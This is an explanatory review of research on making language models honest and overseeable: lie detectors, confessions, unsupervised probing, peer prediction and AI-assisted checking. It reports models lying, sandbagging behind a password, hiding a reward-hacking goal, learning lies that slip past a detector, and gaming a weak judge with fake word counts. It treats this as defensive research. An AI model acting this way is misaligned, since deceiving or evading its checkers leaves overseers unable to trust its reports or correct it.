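Many of the results looked encouraging. A model trained on easy Raven's matrices, which are pattern-completion puzzles, scored 75 percent on much harder ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. (The paper calls this figure accuracy in one place and elicitation in another, but the two are probably close because models trained directly on such puzzles did very well.) A model trained on Python programming reached 87 percent elicitation on questions about American history.

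One possible explanation is that the model had learned to judge whether a response follows the instruction. Clymer and colleagues tested this with datasets in which the right response differs from what people tend to write or from what a helpful person would normally say. One dataset draws on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, like the one about the broken mirror. The table shows how often the model picked the right response. Before training, it picked whichever response was more probable as text.

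| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | After training | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python programming | Common misconceptions | 40.7% | 58.8% | 93.9% |
| Python programming | Requests for a wrong answer | 18.4% | 42.4% | 95.2% |
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 48.3% | 45.6% | 91.9% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions that people often get wrong | 36.8% | 13.2% | 100% |
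| Pattern puzzles | Users' mistakes that a flatterer would repeat | 51.6% | 94.4% | 96.8% |

Training on programming raised the model's accuracy on questions about misconceptions from 41 to 59 percent, far short of the 94 percent it could reach. Training on a mixture of everyday instructions and exam questions did little better, reaching about 64 percent, judging by the reported figures.

GENIES measures whether a model favours responses that follow instructions, so a model that always preferred true statements would fail the test in the row on requests for a wrong answer. The part on misconceptions bears most directly on truthfulness.

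Across all 69 pairs, the trained model chose the right response 66 percent of the time, slightly less often than it chose the response the untrained model rated more probable as text (70 percent). Larger models did better on the ordinary pairs but not, on average, on the pairs designed to expose mistakes. Clymer and colleagues also tried methods for finding a useful pattern in the model's internal activity. The best of these beat standard training on average, but on 6 of the 15 hardest pairs it did about as well as guessing or worse.

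For most pairs the researchers tried, replacing 6 of the 650 training examples with examples of the tested kind completely changed the result. This helps a developer who can label a few misconceptions, but not one working on a subject where nobody knows the answers, because they would have no labeled examples to add.

The model probably knew the truth about most of the misconceptions, although the 650 examples used to measure its capability may have taught it some facts or revealed a pattern in the answers. The puzzles were harder than the training examples, but a wrong answer to a puzzle isn't a lie. The misconceptions were more tempting than the training examples, which is different from being harder. The set-up didn't test whether the model would behave differently when it expected its answers not to be checked.

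### Five dishonest models

Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tried to make sure that the models they tested knew the truth. They counted a statement as a lie if the model believed it was false, whether or not the model intended to deceive anyone. They used five settings in which a Claude model often lies.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
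|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | Gives a wrong answer when the user seems to be planning harm | It answers correctly when the same question is neutral |
| Pressure from a role | Lies because its role calls for it, for example as a campaign worker | It answers correctly outside the role |
| Password | Does badly on mathematics problems unless the prompt contains a password | It solves the same problems when given the password |
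| Secret instruction | Obeys an encrypted instruction and denies that there is one | It also obeys encrypted instructions it has never seen |
| Hidden goal | Exploits the biases of reward models and conceals this | Unusual prompts sometimes get it to reveal the goal |

The first two settings use the commercial model Claude Sonnet 3.7. For the other three, researchers trained a model to be dishonest.

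Wang and colleagues did not let any method use labels or examples from these settings, so all the training was on unrelated material. In one training example, hidden instructions tell a chatbot to play down serious car faults. A driver reports a grinding noise when braking, and the chatbot says it sounds normal. When the driver asks whether this advice was honest, the chatbot admits it wasn't. In other examples, a chatbot reveals its harmful instructions when asked about them.

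This training raised the average rate of honest responses from 27 to 52 percent. Adding a prompt that put the model in an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65 percent. Further training on code, ordinary instructions or web text had clearly less effect, so the improvement didn't come merely from disrupting a fragile habit of lying.

Results varied widely around this average. The best combination raised honesty to about 80 percent or higher for harmful intent, role pressure and the secret instruction. On the mathematics problems, it recovered 58 percent of the model's performance with the password. Honesty was lowest in the hidden-goal setting, where it reached 36 percent with honesty training and only 10 percent with prompts alone. What the model knows is also least certain in this setting, because it is harder to establish that a model knows its own goals than that it knows a fact.

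Some of the transfer was between similar settings. The researchers point out that the examples about harmful instructions resemble the role-pressure setting. The transfer from car brakes to encrypted instructions is more impressive because the two are much less alike. The encrypted setting also imitates the competence limit, because an overseer who can't read the cipher can't tell whether the model's denial is true. But the cipher only shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. None of the questions was too hard for the researchers, or harder than the training examples in the sense the proposal requires.

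The password setting comes closest to testing a model that can tell which cases to be honest about. The model had a clear signal for when to do badly, and honesty training on other subjects partly overcame it. But its wrong answers may not have been lies. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it called 77 percent of the wrong solutions wrong, but also 40 percent of the right ones.

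### Can the model spot its own lies?

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies after the fact. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest response. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

The simplest method was to show the model a transcript of its own conversation and ask whether it contained any falsehoods. This gave an average AUROC of 0.82, even though three of the models had been trained to lie. Honesty training combined with the special prompt raised the average to 0.88. Methods that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse.

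The result may be good partly because nobody had trained these models to stand by their lies. A model that repeated the same lie in every context would be harder to catch by asking it again, and the researchers put little effort into building one.

A detector's false alarm rate also matters for everyday monitoring. Most of the detectors flagged about 5 percent of responses to ordinary requests, and some of those responses did contain errors. If lies are rare, most flagged responses will be false alarms. Reading only the flagged responses is still much less work than reading everything, which helps under a cost limit, but under a competence limit the readers might not be able to tell which ones are lies.

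Asking repeatedly has the same strength and weakness. In four of the five settings, a model with an honesty prompt gave at least one honest response in four tries more often than a model with honesty training did in one. An auditor who hears one admission and three denials can investigate the admission, but if that isn't possible, the auditor still doesn't know which response to believe.

### Training with a lie detector

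If a detector works, a developer may want to use it in training. Wang and colleagues mention this possibility but didn't test whether their methods would still work after being used that way. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this with their own detectors in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive response. In one conversation, a chatbot has an internal log showing that a company's app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. Cundy and Gleave count a response as deceptive only if it contradicts information in the conversation, so the model certainly had access to the truth.

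The experiment imitates a developer who can afford only a few careful checks:

1. Expensive checkers, who recognise lies, label 5 percent of the conversations.
2. The researchers use these labels to train a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity.
3. Cheap checkers, who prefer a lie if they don't recognise it, label the rest with the detector's help.
4. The researchers train the model on these labels.

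The experiment simulated its checkers with a formula that gave 1 point for a truthful response, −1 for a lie that the detector caught, and 2 for a lie that it missed. This left an incentive to lie when the lie would go undetected.

The outcome depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. Cundy and Gleave first used a training method in which the model writes its own responses and a reward model scores them. When the detector caught 95 percent of lies, 8 percent of the trained model's responses were lies, compared with 93 percent when it caught 57 percent. The share of lies fell abruptly once the detector caught roughly 70 to 75 percent of them.

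Simple arithmetic helps to explain what the model learned. If a detector catches a share t of lies at random, a lie earns on average:

2 × (1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Lying then earns more reward than telling the truth only if t is below one third. At 57 percent, a lie would earn about 0.3 points and the truth 1 point, so a model that lied indiscriminately would earn less than one that told the truth. The model lied anyway, and the detector used in training missed most of its lies, which implies that the model had learned to produce the kind of lie the detector missed.

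The model was also more honest under two other conditions. The first was a strong penalty for drifting away from the original model, like the penalty used for InstructGPT. With a detector that caught about 70 percent of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while with a very weak penalty about 90 percent of responses were undetected lies. The second was a training method with less exploration. When the model learned only from a fixed set of response pairs, without trying out its own responses, it lied less than 25 percent of the time at realistic detection rates. But methods with more exploration generally produce more capable models, so developers have a reason to use them.

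Cundy and Gleave recommend using detectors that catch more than 90 percent of lies, along with a separate detector that is not used in training. In their experiment, a detector that caught about 91 percent of lies wrongly flagged only about 1 percent of truthful responses. But the training and test conversations came from the same dataset, and detectors usually do worse on unfamiliar material. The experiment therefore did not test transfer to harder questions, or even to other subjects.

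Cundy and Gleave's study is relevant because it shows what can happen to answers that escape the check. The models could learn from their rewards which lies went unpunished, and under unfavourable conditions they did. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and Cundy and Gleave are unsure what would happen with much larger ones. Detectors tend to improve with model size, but larger models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses.

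### Rewarding a separate confession

A developer can also leave the reward for the answer unchanged and add a second reward for admitting misconduct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model is asked to list the instructions its answer should have followed, state whether it followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores this confession for honesty alone. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated keeps that reward and earns another if it admits to cheating.

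The researchers then tried the model on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases. The share of violations it concealed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be a tenth if the model broke them in 44 percent of cases, but half if it broke them in 8.8 percent.

A more revealing experiment used a judge that was easy to fool. One task was to write a letter in which the sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its real length. As training went on, the judge became less accurate on the letters but more accurate on the confessions, even though it was the same weak judge. By the end, the model confessed to nearly all of its violations.

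Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this by the relative difficulty of lying and telling the truth. Solving a hard task may be almost impossible, so cheating pays. Admitting to the cheating is easy, and the judge can easily confirm it because the confession points to the place where it happened. Suppose the judge accepts a true admission with probability h and a false denial with probability d. Honesty earns more whenever:

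h > d

In the letter task, h was probably close to 1, because even a poor judge can count the words in a sentence once someone points it out. A false denial might succeed half the time. This gives confessions an advantage over training on approval alone, and nobody has to know in advance whether the model misbehaved.

The inequality also shows where the method could fail. If the judge would almost never find a flaw unaided, d may be 0.98. If the flaw is also hard to understand, the judge may accept only 90 percent of true admissions, and then a denial earns more. An admission gives the judge something specific to check, while a denial can be as hard to check as the answer itself. A model that predicts well what its judge will miss could admit everything the judge might find and deny the rest, much as a human simulator would.

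According to OpenAI, almost all the failures to confess happened because the model was confused or didn't realise it had made a mistake. This fits the idea that confessions reveal only what the model knows. The tests covered kinds of misbehaviour outside the confession training, but they were not aimed at work too advanced for a judge to assess.

Barak and colleagues later compared a somewhat improved version of the model before and after confession training. Training made the model much more likely to name the instruction it had broken when it had behaved badly, and made little difference when it had behaved well. An apparent exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model reads that a score above 50 percent will prevent its release. After training, more of its confessions seemed to fall short. In most of these borderline cases, the model admitted that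 it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit, and the motive may be more important for a reader to know.

They also acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about but not to what they didn't think to ask. But confession training needs no special test cases, so developers could include it in all of a model's reinforcement learning. The model would then have less opportunity to learn that honesty is required only in situations that look like safety tests. The published experiments were small, and OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept.

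### An observer with the same weights

Wang and colleagues also tried giving a model a separate honest persona, but this worked no better than general honesty training. The persona still lied sometimes, and training it to be honest made the ordinary assistant more honest too. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) also uses a separate role, and trains it on questions whose answers can be checked by running the model.

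The experiment used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The researchers added a role called the observer, which shares the assistant's network but answers questions about the assistant in the third person. They trained it in two stages:

1. The observer sees a prompt and predicts something about the assistant's reply, which the researchers check against five actual replies. In other examples, a hidden instruction has told the assistant to talk like a pirate, say, and the observer has to explain the reply without seeing the instruction.
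2. The observer reasons before answering harder questions, such as how likely the assistant is to behave in a certain way if somebody edits the prompt. The researchers run the assistant many times on the edited prompt and reward the observer with the quadratic score.

This is close to the proposal to reward truthful answers on checkable tasks, including the reward for calibrated probabilities. The researchers then asked about kinds of misconduct the training had not covered, such as lying, cheating on programming tasks and changing a moral judgement to please the user. The table gives each method's average AUROC over five tests, without reasoning before the answer.

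| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Trained observer | 0.907 |
| The same training applied to the assistant | 0.877 |
| General honesty training, following Wang and colleagues | 0.864 |
| A different, more capable model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| A model that interprets the assistant's internal activity | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant directly | 0.776 |

The advantage over general honesty training is modest, and it shrinks to 0.907 against 0.884 if the honesty-trained model also gets a suitable prompt. Most of the advantage came from two tests, one on flattering the user and one on whether irrelevant information about values had affected the assistant's numerical estimates. The observer did slightly worse than the best alternative on lies told when the user seemed to intend harm, where the assistant most clearly knew the right answer. The test of cheating had only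 40 examples.

Training with the quadratic score improved the observer's answers when it reasoned first, from 0.719 to 0.823. That is still well below the 0.907 it reached without reasoning, so the stage of training that most resembles the proposal didn't produce the best result.

The researchers argue that the observer benefits from access to the assistant's own computation. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data, reached only 0.684 and 0.647. This is some evidence for the claim, but an outside model without that training reached 0.828. The training may have made the two larger models worse at reading transcripts, in which case the comparison overstates the value of that access.

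The method is attractive because questions about a model's own behaviour are unusually easy to check. For example, a person can test whether the model would change its answer if the user disagreed, without understanding the proof behind that answer. But because the observer answers questions about behaviour, it might reveal that the assistant doubts its own proof, yet could miss an error in a proof the assistant believes. The tests covered new kinds of questions but not harder work, and they didn't examine whether the observer would be less accurate when it could tell that nobody would check its answers.

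### How far the experiments reach

The table sets the experiments against the three questions.

| Experiment | Did the model know the truth? | How did the test differ from training? | Could the model tell what would be checked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, misconceptions | Probably, in most cases | New topic and more tempting errors | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues, honesty training | Yes in most settings, less clearly for the hidden goal | New topics and kinds of lie | Not tested, though one model had a password as a cue |
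| Cundy and Gleave, lie detectors | Yes, the truth was in the conversation | Hardly at all | It could learn which lies went unpunished |
| OpenAI, confessions | Usually, and most failures came from confusion | New kinds of misbehaviour | Not tested |
| *Introspective Oversight*, observer | Clearly in some tests, such as lies under harmful intent | New kinds of questions about itself | Not tested |

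Honesty carries over between subjects to some extent. Training on admissions about car repairs also improved honesty about encrypted instructions, which would not have happened if honesty were a separate habit for each subject. But honesty after training ranged from about a third to over 80 percent across subjects, which is too wide a range for a single trait that training could simply switch on.

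No experiment here tests whether a model that knows the answer will give it when the question is harder than any it was trained to answer honestly. Clymer and colleagues used harder puzzles but measured skill, not honesty. The other experiments measured honesty, but only on questions people could judge. So there is no direct evidence either way on whether honesty survives a large increase in difficulty.

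The results with lie detectors are the most worrying, but they don't apply to every version of the proposal. Cundy and Gleave's model lied because undetected lies earned more reward than truthful answers. A fixed reward for all unchecked answers removes that incentive, but training on people's approval of those answers can restore it.

Developers' own measurements can't easily show whether honesty carries over to unchecked questions. For example, Apollo Research found that GPT-5.5 lied about an impossible programming task, but outsiders don't know which similar tasks OpenAI had checked during training. They can't tell whether the model lied because honesty learned on checked tasks failed to carry over or because the training never rewarded honesty.

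## Can truthfulness be rewarded when nobody knows the answer?

Some researchers try to reward truthfulness on questions nobody can check by scoring answers without knowing the right one. The score can depend on how well a model's answers fit together, how well they fit another model's answers, or what specialists can rule out about a problem they can't solve. Each approach assumes something about how true answers differ from false ones, and developers can test that assumption only on questions with known answers.

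### Opposite values for a statement and its negation

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched for what a language model knows with a consistency requirement like those used to test chess engines. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the model's internal activity instead of its answers:

1. They turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
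2. They run both statements through the model and record its internal activity. They then subtract the average for all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" recording, and do the same for "No", so that the last word alone doesn't separate them.
3. They train a linear probe to turn each recording into a probability that the statement is true.

The probe gets no right answers. If it gives the "Yes" statement probability p⁺ and the "No" statement probability p⁻, training minimises:

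loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when either probability is zero, which discourages the probe from answering 50 percent to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 percent, and probes trained on correct labels reached 83.7 percent. When the researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's did not fall. The loss doesn't determine which answer is "yes", because swapping the two probabilities in every pair leaves it unchanged. Burns and colleagues reported whichever interpretation was more accurate, which requires knowing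 some correct answers.

The method assumes that few features other than truth give a statement and its negation opposite values. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any way of sorting questions into two groups can produce such opposite values. For example, a probe could call "Yes" true for every question with an even number of words and "No" true for the rest. Its loss would be zero, although the number of words in a question has nothing to do with which answer is correct.

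The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, so they tested this with film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative. They added the word "banana" or "shed" to each review at random. The probes' accuracy fell to chance, and many had learned to detect the added word. In a more realistic version, each prompt contained a randomly chosen opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In a third test, the prompt described only Alice's general views, and almost half of the CCS probes learned to predict her opinion on the questions those views affected.

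Farquhar and colleagues expect that later methods will also struggle to separate what a model knows from what a character it simulates would believe, which is the same problem as telling an honest reporter from a human simulator. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) locates the problem in step 2. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the statements, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

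### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels in which a model can predict each label from all the others. For instance, a model that sees "honesty is more harmless than lying" marked true will expect "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" to be true as well. The score for a set of labels is:

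score = α × Σ log P(label | its example, all the other labelled examples) − contradictions

The number α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction occurs when two different answers to the same problem both count as true, or when A is better than B and B is better than A. This part prevents a trivial solution, because a set in which every label is "true" is very easy to predict. The search works as follows:

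1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example, gives it the label the model finds most probable, and resolves any contradictions.
3. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it doesn't get stuck with a poor set of labels.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, and the researchers then train the model on the resulting labels.

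The table compares the accuracy of models trained on these labels with that of models trained on external labels. Wen and colleagues did not report a CCS result for the last task.

| Task | ICM | Outside labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to arithmetic word problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
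| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | – |

The result on misconceptions is encouraging because the search didn't settle on popular beliefs, even though they are also fairly coherent. But people wrote the answer key, so the test can't distinguish truth from informed opinion. The blog task comes closer to doing so, since people got only about 60 percent right. Even there, the model may have had few human mistakes to imitate, because people rarely write down guesses about a blogger's gender.

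The researchers also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. In each pair of poems, they counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but told the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than guessing, because mentioning the sun was not part of the model's concept of a good poem. ICM therefore depends on truth being the concept the model most naturally uses to answer the question.

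In a larger test, ICM labeled 5,000 comparisons, which were then used to train a reward model for a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. The resulting assistant did about as well on average as one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. These scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they measure how well the assistant's answers fit what that model rewards.

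*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proposes that ICM and debate work by making a model's answers to many questions more probable when taken together. This amounts to preferring simple explanations, where the original pretrained model determines what counts as simple. For a model pretrained on human writing, a common human view may be as simple as the truth, in which case this preference would not favor the truth.

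### Who can predict whom?

Another way to compare models without knowing the truth is to check whether they can predict each other's answers. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted a method called peer prediction from economic theory. Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle in their slides for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The puzzle is how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The answer is 4, not the obvious 3, because going around the larger circle adds a turn. Two models each answer the puzzle and guess the other's answer.

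| Model | Its answer | Its guess about the other |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 3 |
| Bob | 3 | 3 |

Alice predicted Bob's answer but Bob didn't predict hers, so someone who can't solve the puzzle can still conclude that Alice probably knows more. A model that understands the extra turn can also see the tempting mistake, but a model that makes the mistake has no reason to expect anyone to answer 4.

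This version assumes that both models are honest. If developers rewarded a model for predicting others and for being hard to predict, it could give random answers. The version for training therefore uses a third model, called the expert, which estimates the probability of Bob's answer before and after reading Alice's. Alice's score is:

score = log P(Bob's answer, given Alice's) − log P(Bob's answer)

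Alice scores about 0.69 if her answer raises the expert's estimate from 25 to 50 percent, and about −0.92 if it lowers the estimate from 25 to 10 percent. Every model takes a turn as Alice and as Bob.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models have the same prior beliefs about how the answers relate, none can expect to gain by lying while the others are honest. No other stable arrangement gives them a higher expected score. When the models' beliefs differ, the guarantee holds approximately if the group is large and varied. But the proofs don't cover models that coordinate their lies. If every model swapped "true" and "false", and the expert understood the code, all the scores would stay the same. Using an expert that reads only ordinary English would make this kind of collusion harder.

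To test the method, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of the original model answer questions, with one copy told to deceive, and an expert model with only 135 million parameters scored the answers. Training the deceptive model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones restored most of its lost accuracy. Having a judge with 7 billion parameters grade the answers directly worked less well.

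In several tests the method worked better when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. If the expert can answer the question itself, Alice's answer has little effect on its estimate, whether that answer is good or misleading. This is promising for weak overseers, but performance varied greatly by subject. The correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Training on these scores could make a model less accurate in some subjects.

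Whether honest models score higher also depends on how many participants are lying. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, the liars scored higher when at least two were lying. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher when two were lying, but the results were mixed with three. Developers who don't know which models are honest can't easily confirm that the liars are in the minority.

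### Disagreement between model families

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses a second model, the verifier, to find answers that are likely to be wrong. The verifier reads the first model's answer, and a surprise score measures how improbable the words are according to the verifier. The score is 2 if the verifier gives each word a 50 percent chance, and 100 if it gives each word a 1 percent chance. The researchers also measure how uncertain the verifier is about the next word at each point. The method can expose errors that the first model makes with full confidence, such as giving 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War.

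The table shows the average AUROC for spotting wrong answers (guessing gives 0.5). The last column gives the better of the two verifier measures for each task.

| Task | The first model's own uncertainty | A second model's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 0.595 | 0.727 |
| Trivia with a supporting text | 0.732 | 0.743 |
| Trivia without a supporting text | 0.779 | 0.750 |
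| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 0.584 | 0.623 |

The second model helped most on exam questions, where models of similar size from different families often worked well together. On arithmetic, having the verifier solve the problem itself and compare answers was much more effective. This gave an AUROC of 0.898 for pairs with a clear difference in accuracy, but it takes more computation.

This depends on the two models making different mistakes. Suppose each gets 20 percent of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent and random, they will agree on about 65 percent of the questions, and only about 2 percent of the agreed answers will be wrong. If they make exactly the same errors, they will always agree, and 20 percent of the agreed answers will be wrong.

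The signal failed for one pair of models whose accuracy on trivia differed by only a point. The verifier's surprise had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing, while the uncertainty of the model it checked reached 0.847. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to shared gaps in knowledge. They never used a verifier less accurate than the model it checked, so their results are little evidence about overseeing a model more capable than any available verifier.

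### Specialists who can only rule answers out

A heart specialist who can't diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such rejections to estimate an AI's accuracy. Each option of a multiple-choice question belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, and a "no" rules out one option.

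Suppose there are four options and the AI is right with probability A. A right answer always avoids the rejected option. A wrong answer is equally likely to be any of the three wrong options the specialist could have rejected, so it avoids the rejected one two times in three. The share q of the AI's answers that avoid the rejected option should therefore be:

q = A + (1 − A) × 2/3

Solving for A gives:

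A = 3q − 2

If the AI avoids the rejected option on 270 of 300 four-option questions, q is 0.9 and its estimated accuracy is 70 percent. An AI that guesses at random would avoid it 75 percent of the time, giving the correct estimate of 25 percent. For K options, estimated accuracy is A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Rejections contain less information than full answers. When an AI is right 70 percent of the time on four-option questions, about 386 rejections estimate its accuracy as precisely as 100 full answers. When it is right 20 percent of the time on 16-option questions, matching 100 full answers takes about 7,100 rejections.

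On medical licensing questions, 300 rejections gave an average accuracy estimate of 92.7 percent for one model, the same as its accuracy on the full set. On a smaller set of hard science questions, 120 rejections gave an average estimate of 59.2 percent, close to the full-set accuracy of 59.5 percent, but a single estimate had a typical error of more than 9 points. Yin and colleagues also used rejections to guide an automated search for better AI agents, which outperformed hand-designed ones on three sets of questions. For each set, they reported the better of two versions of the score, which makes the result look somewhat stronger. They generated the rejections from known answers, so the tests did not include the mistakes real specialists might make.

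Real specialists would make some mistakes. If they wrongly rejected the right option one time in ten, a perfect AI's estimated accuracy would be only about 90 percent. If one specialist wrongly rejected the right option and another wrongly accepted a different one, an AI could earn more by choosing the wrong option than by telling the truth. The method also requires the right answer to be among the options, and someone competent to judge each option. The researchers suggest that some open-ended work could fit this format, such as tracing a software fault by asking each team of engineers whether it lies in their component.

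### Combining these signals with checked answers

On a limited budget, people can check a random sample of answers to find out whether a signal works for the task, and they can use the signal to decide which answers to check first. When Gorbett and Jana sorted a model's exam answers into five groups by the verifier's surprise, accuracy differed by 74 percentage points between the highest and lowest groups. Checkers could start with the most surprising answers, but they would also need to sample the less surprising ones, which would include any errors the models shared. ICM could label thousands of examples for people to spot-check. In the four-option example, asking specialists for rejections would save money if a rejection cost less than about a quarter as much as a full answer.

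When people lack the expertise to check answers, they can still score them on coherence and agreement, but nobody can confirm that the scores follow the truth. Rejections are more dependable if different people each know part of the answer, as several medical specialists might. Rejections don't help with a proof that nobody can follow, because nobody can reliably rule anything out.

Coherence could strengthen training on checkable tasks by linking checked answers to unchecked ones. A few checked answers would show which of a probe's two readings means "true". If Alice was wrong on any of those questions, the checked answers would also expose a probe that followed her opinion. Labels for harder questions would then have to be consistent with the checked answers, which rules out many false patterns but not a human simulator.

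Peer prediction would add a reward for unchecked answers, which would otherwise all earn the same. The reward is weakest for knowledge that only one model has. In an example from the ICLR slides, Alice gains nothing by reporting knowledge that has no bearing on what the other models believe. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a larger and more varied group, so that no model can be sure it alone has the knowledge, but they call this a heuristic, not a robust solution. A model far ahead of the others would often have knowledge that has no bearing on their beliefs, and would gain nothing by reporting it.

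## Can AI assistance make a hard task checkable?

Developers can also try to make more answers checkable, so that they depend less on a model staying truthful where nobody checks. An AI assistant can help a checker by pointing out a possible flaw, splitting a long argument into short steps, or arguing against an answer. The aim is to raise q, the chance that a checker recognises an error, in cases where more time alone would not.

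### Non-experts with an unreliable assistant

To find out whether such help works, researchers need questions that the checkers can't answer but someone else can. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a design called sandwiching, in which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and stop when they are confident they have succeeded. The experts then grade the result.

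Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, with answer keys in place of the experts. Participants could question the model in a chat but not retrain it. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. The other had five minutes to answer a question about a roughly 5,000-word story.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
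| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. But each group had only four participants, after the researchers excluded one person from each who had beaten the model unaided. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, feedback that overseers of a superhuman model would not have. When the combined vote on an exam question had the highest confidence the scale allowed (99 percent), it was right only 81 percent of the time.

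*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed these data and found that participants did worse on exam questions when they exchanged more than one message with the model. This may be partly because people talk longer about harder questions. But it also fits a simple strategy in which participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

Suppose a participant knows the answers to 43 percent of the exam questions and guesses among four options on the rest. They would score 57 percent, which is what people scored alone. If they instead accept the model's answer to every question they don't know, and the model gets 57 percent of those right, they would score about 76 percent. Participants using the model actually scored 75.4 percent, so they may have shown no skill at spotting its mistakes. For the story questions, the same calculation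 gives 72 percent, below the actual 76.8. Participants in that group could ask the model for a quotation and look it up.

Deferring to the model becomes less effective oversight as the model improves, because fewer questions remain that only the person can answer. Recchia and colleagues therefore gave 192 people questions meant to be difficult without specialist knowledge. GPT-4 got 75 percent of them right, and participants knew it was right most of the time but not always. Half the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. This made them more accurate on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, but not overall.

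In a second study, participants researched GPT-4's long answers online, some with guidance from GPT-4 on what to look up. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. This is consistent with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

### Critiques

A critic is a model that reads an answer and reports what is wrong with it. A flaw that takes a day to find may take a minute to confirm once someone points it out. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models, though the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models were better critics, but their own answers were also harder to criticise.

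*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial of AI reviews at AAAI-26, an AI conference. Survey respondents valued the AI reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed, but complained that the AI nitpicked and misread papers.

Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge decide whether a stronger model's answer is correct. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers, and compared the critic's help with letting the stronger model defend its answer unopposed. In three of five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. The judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

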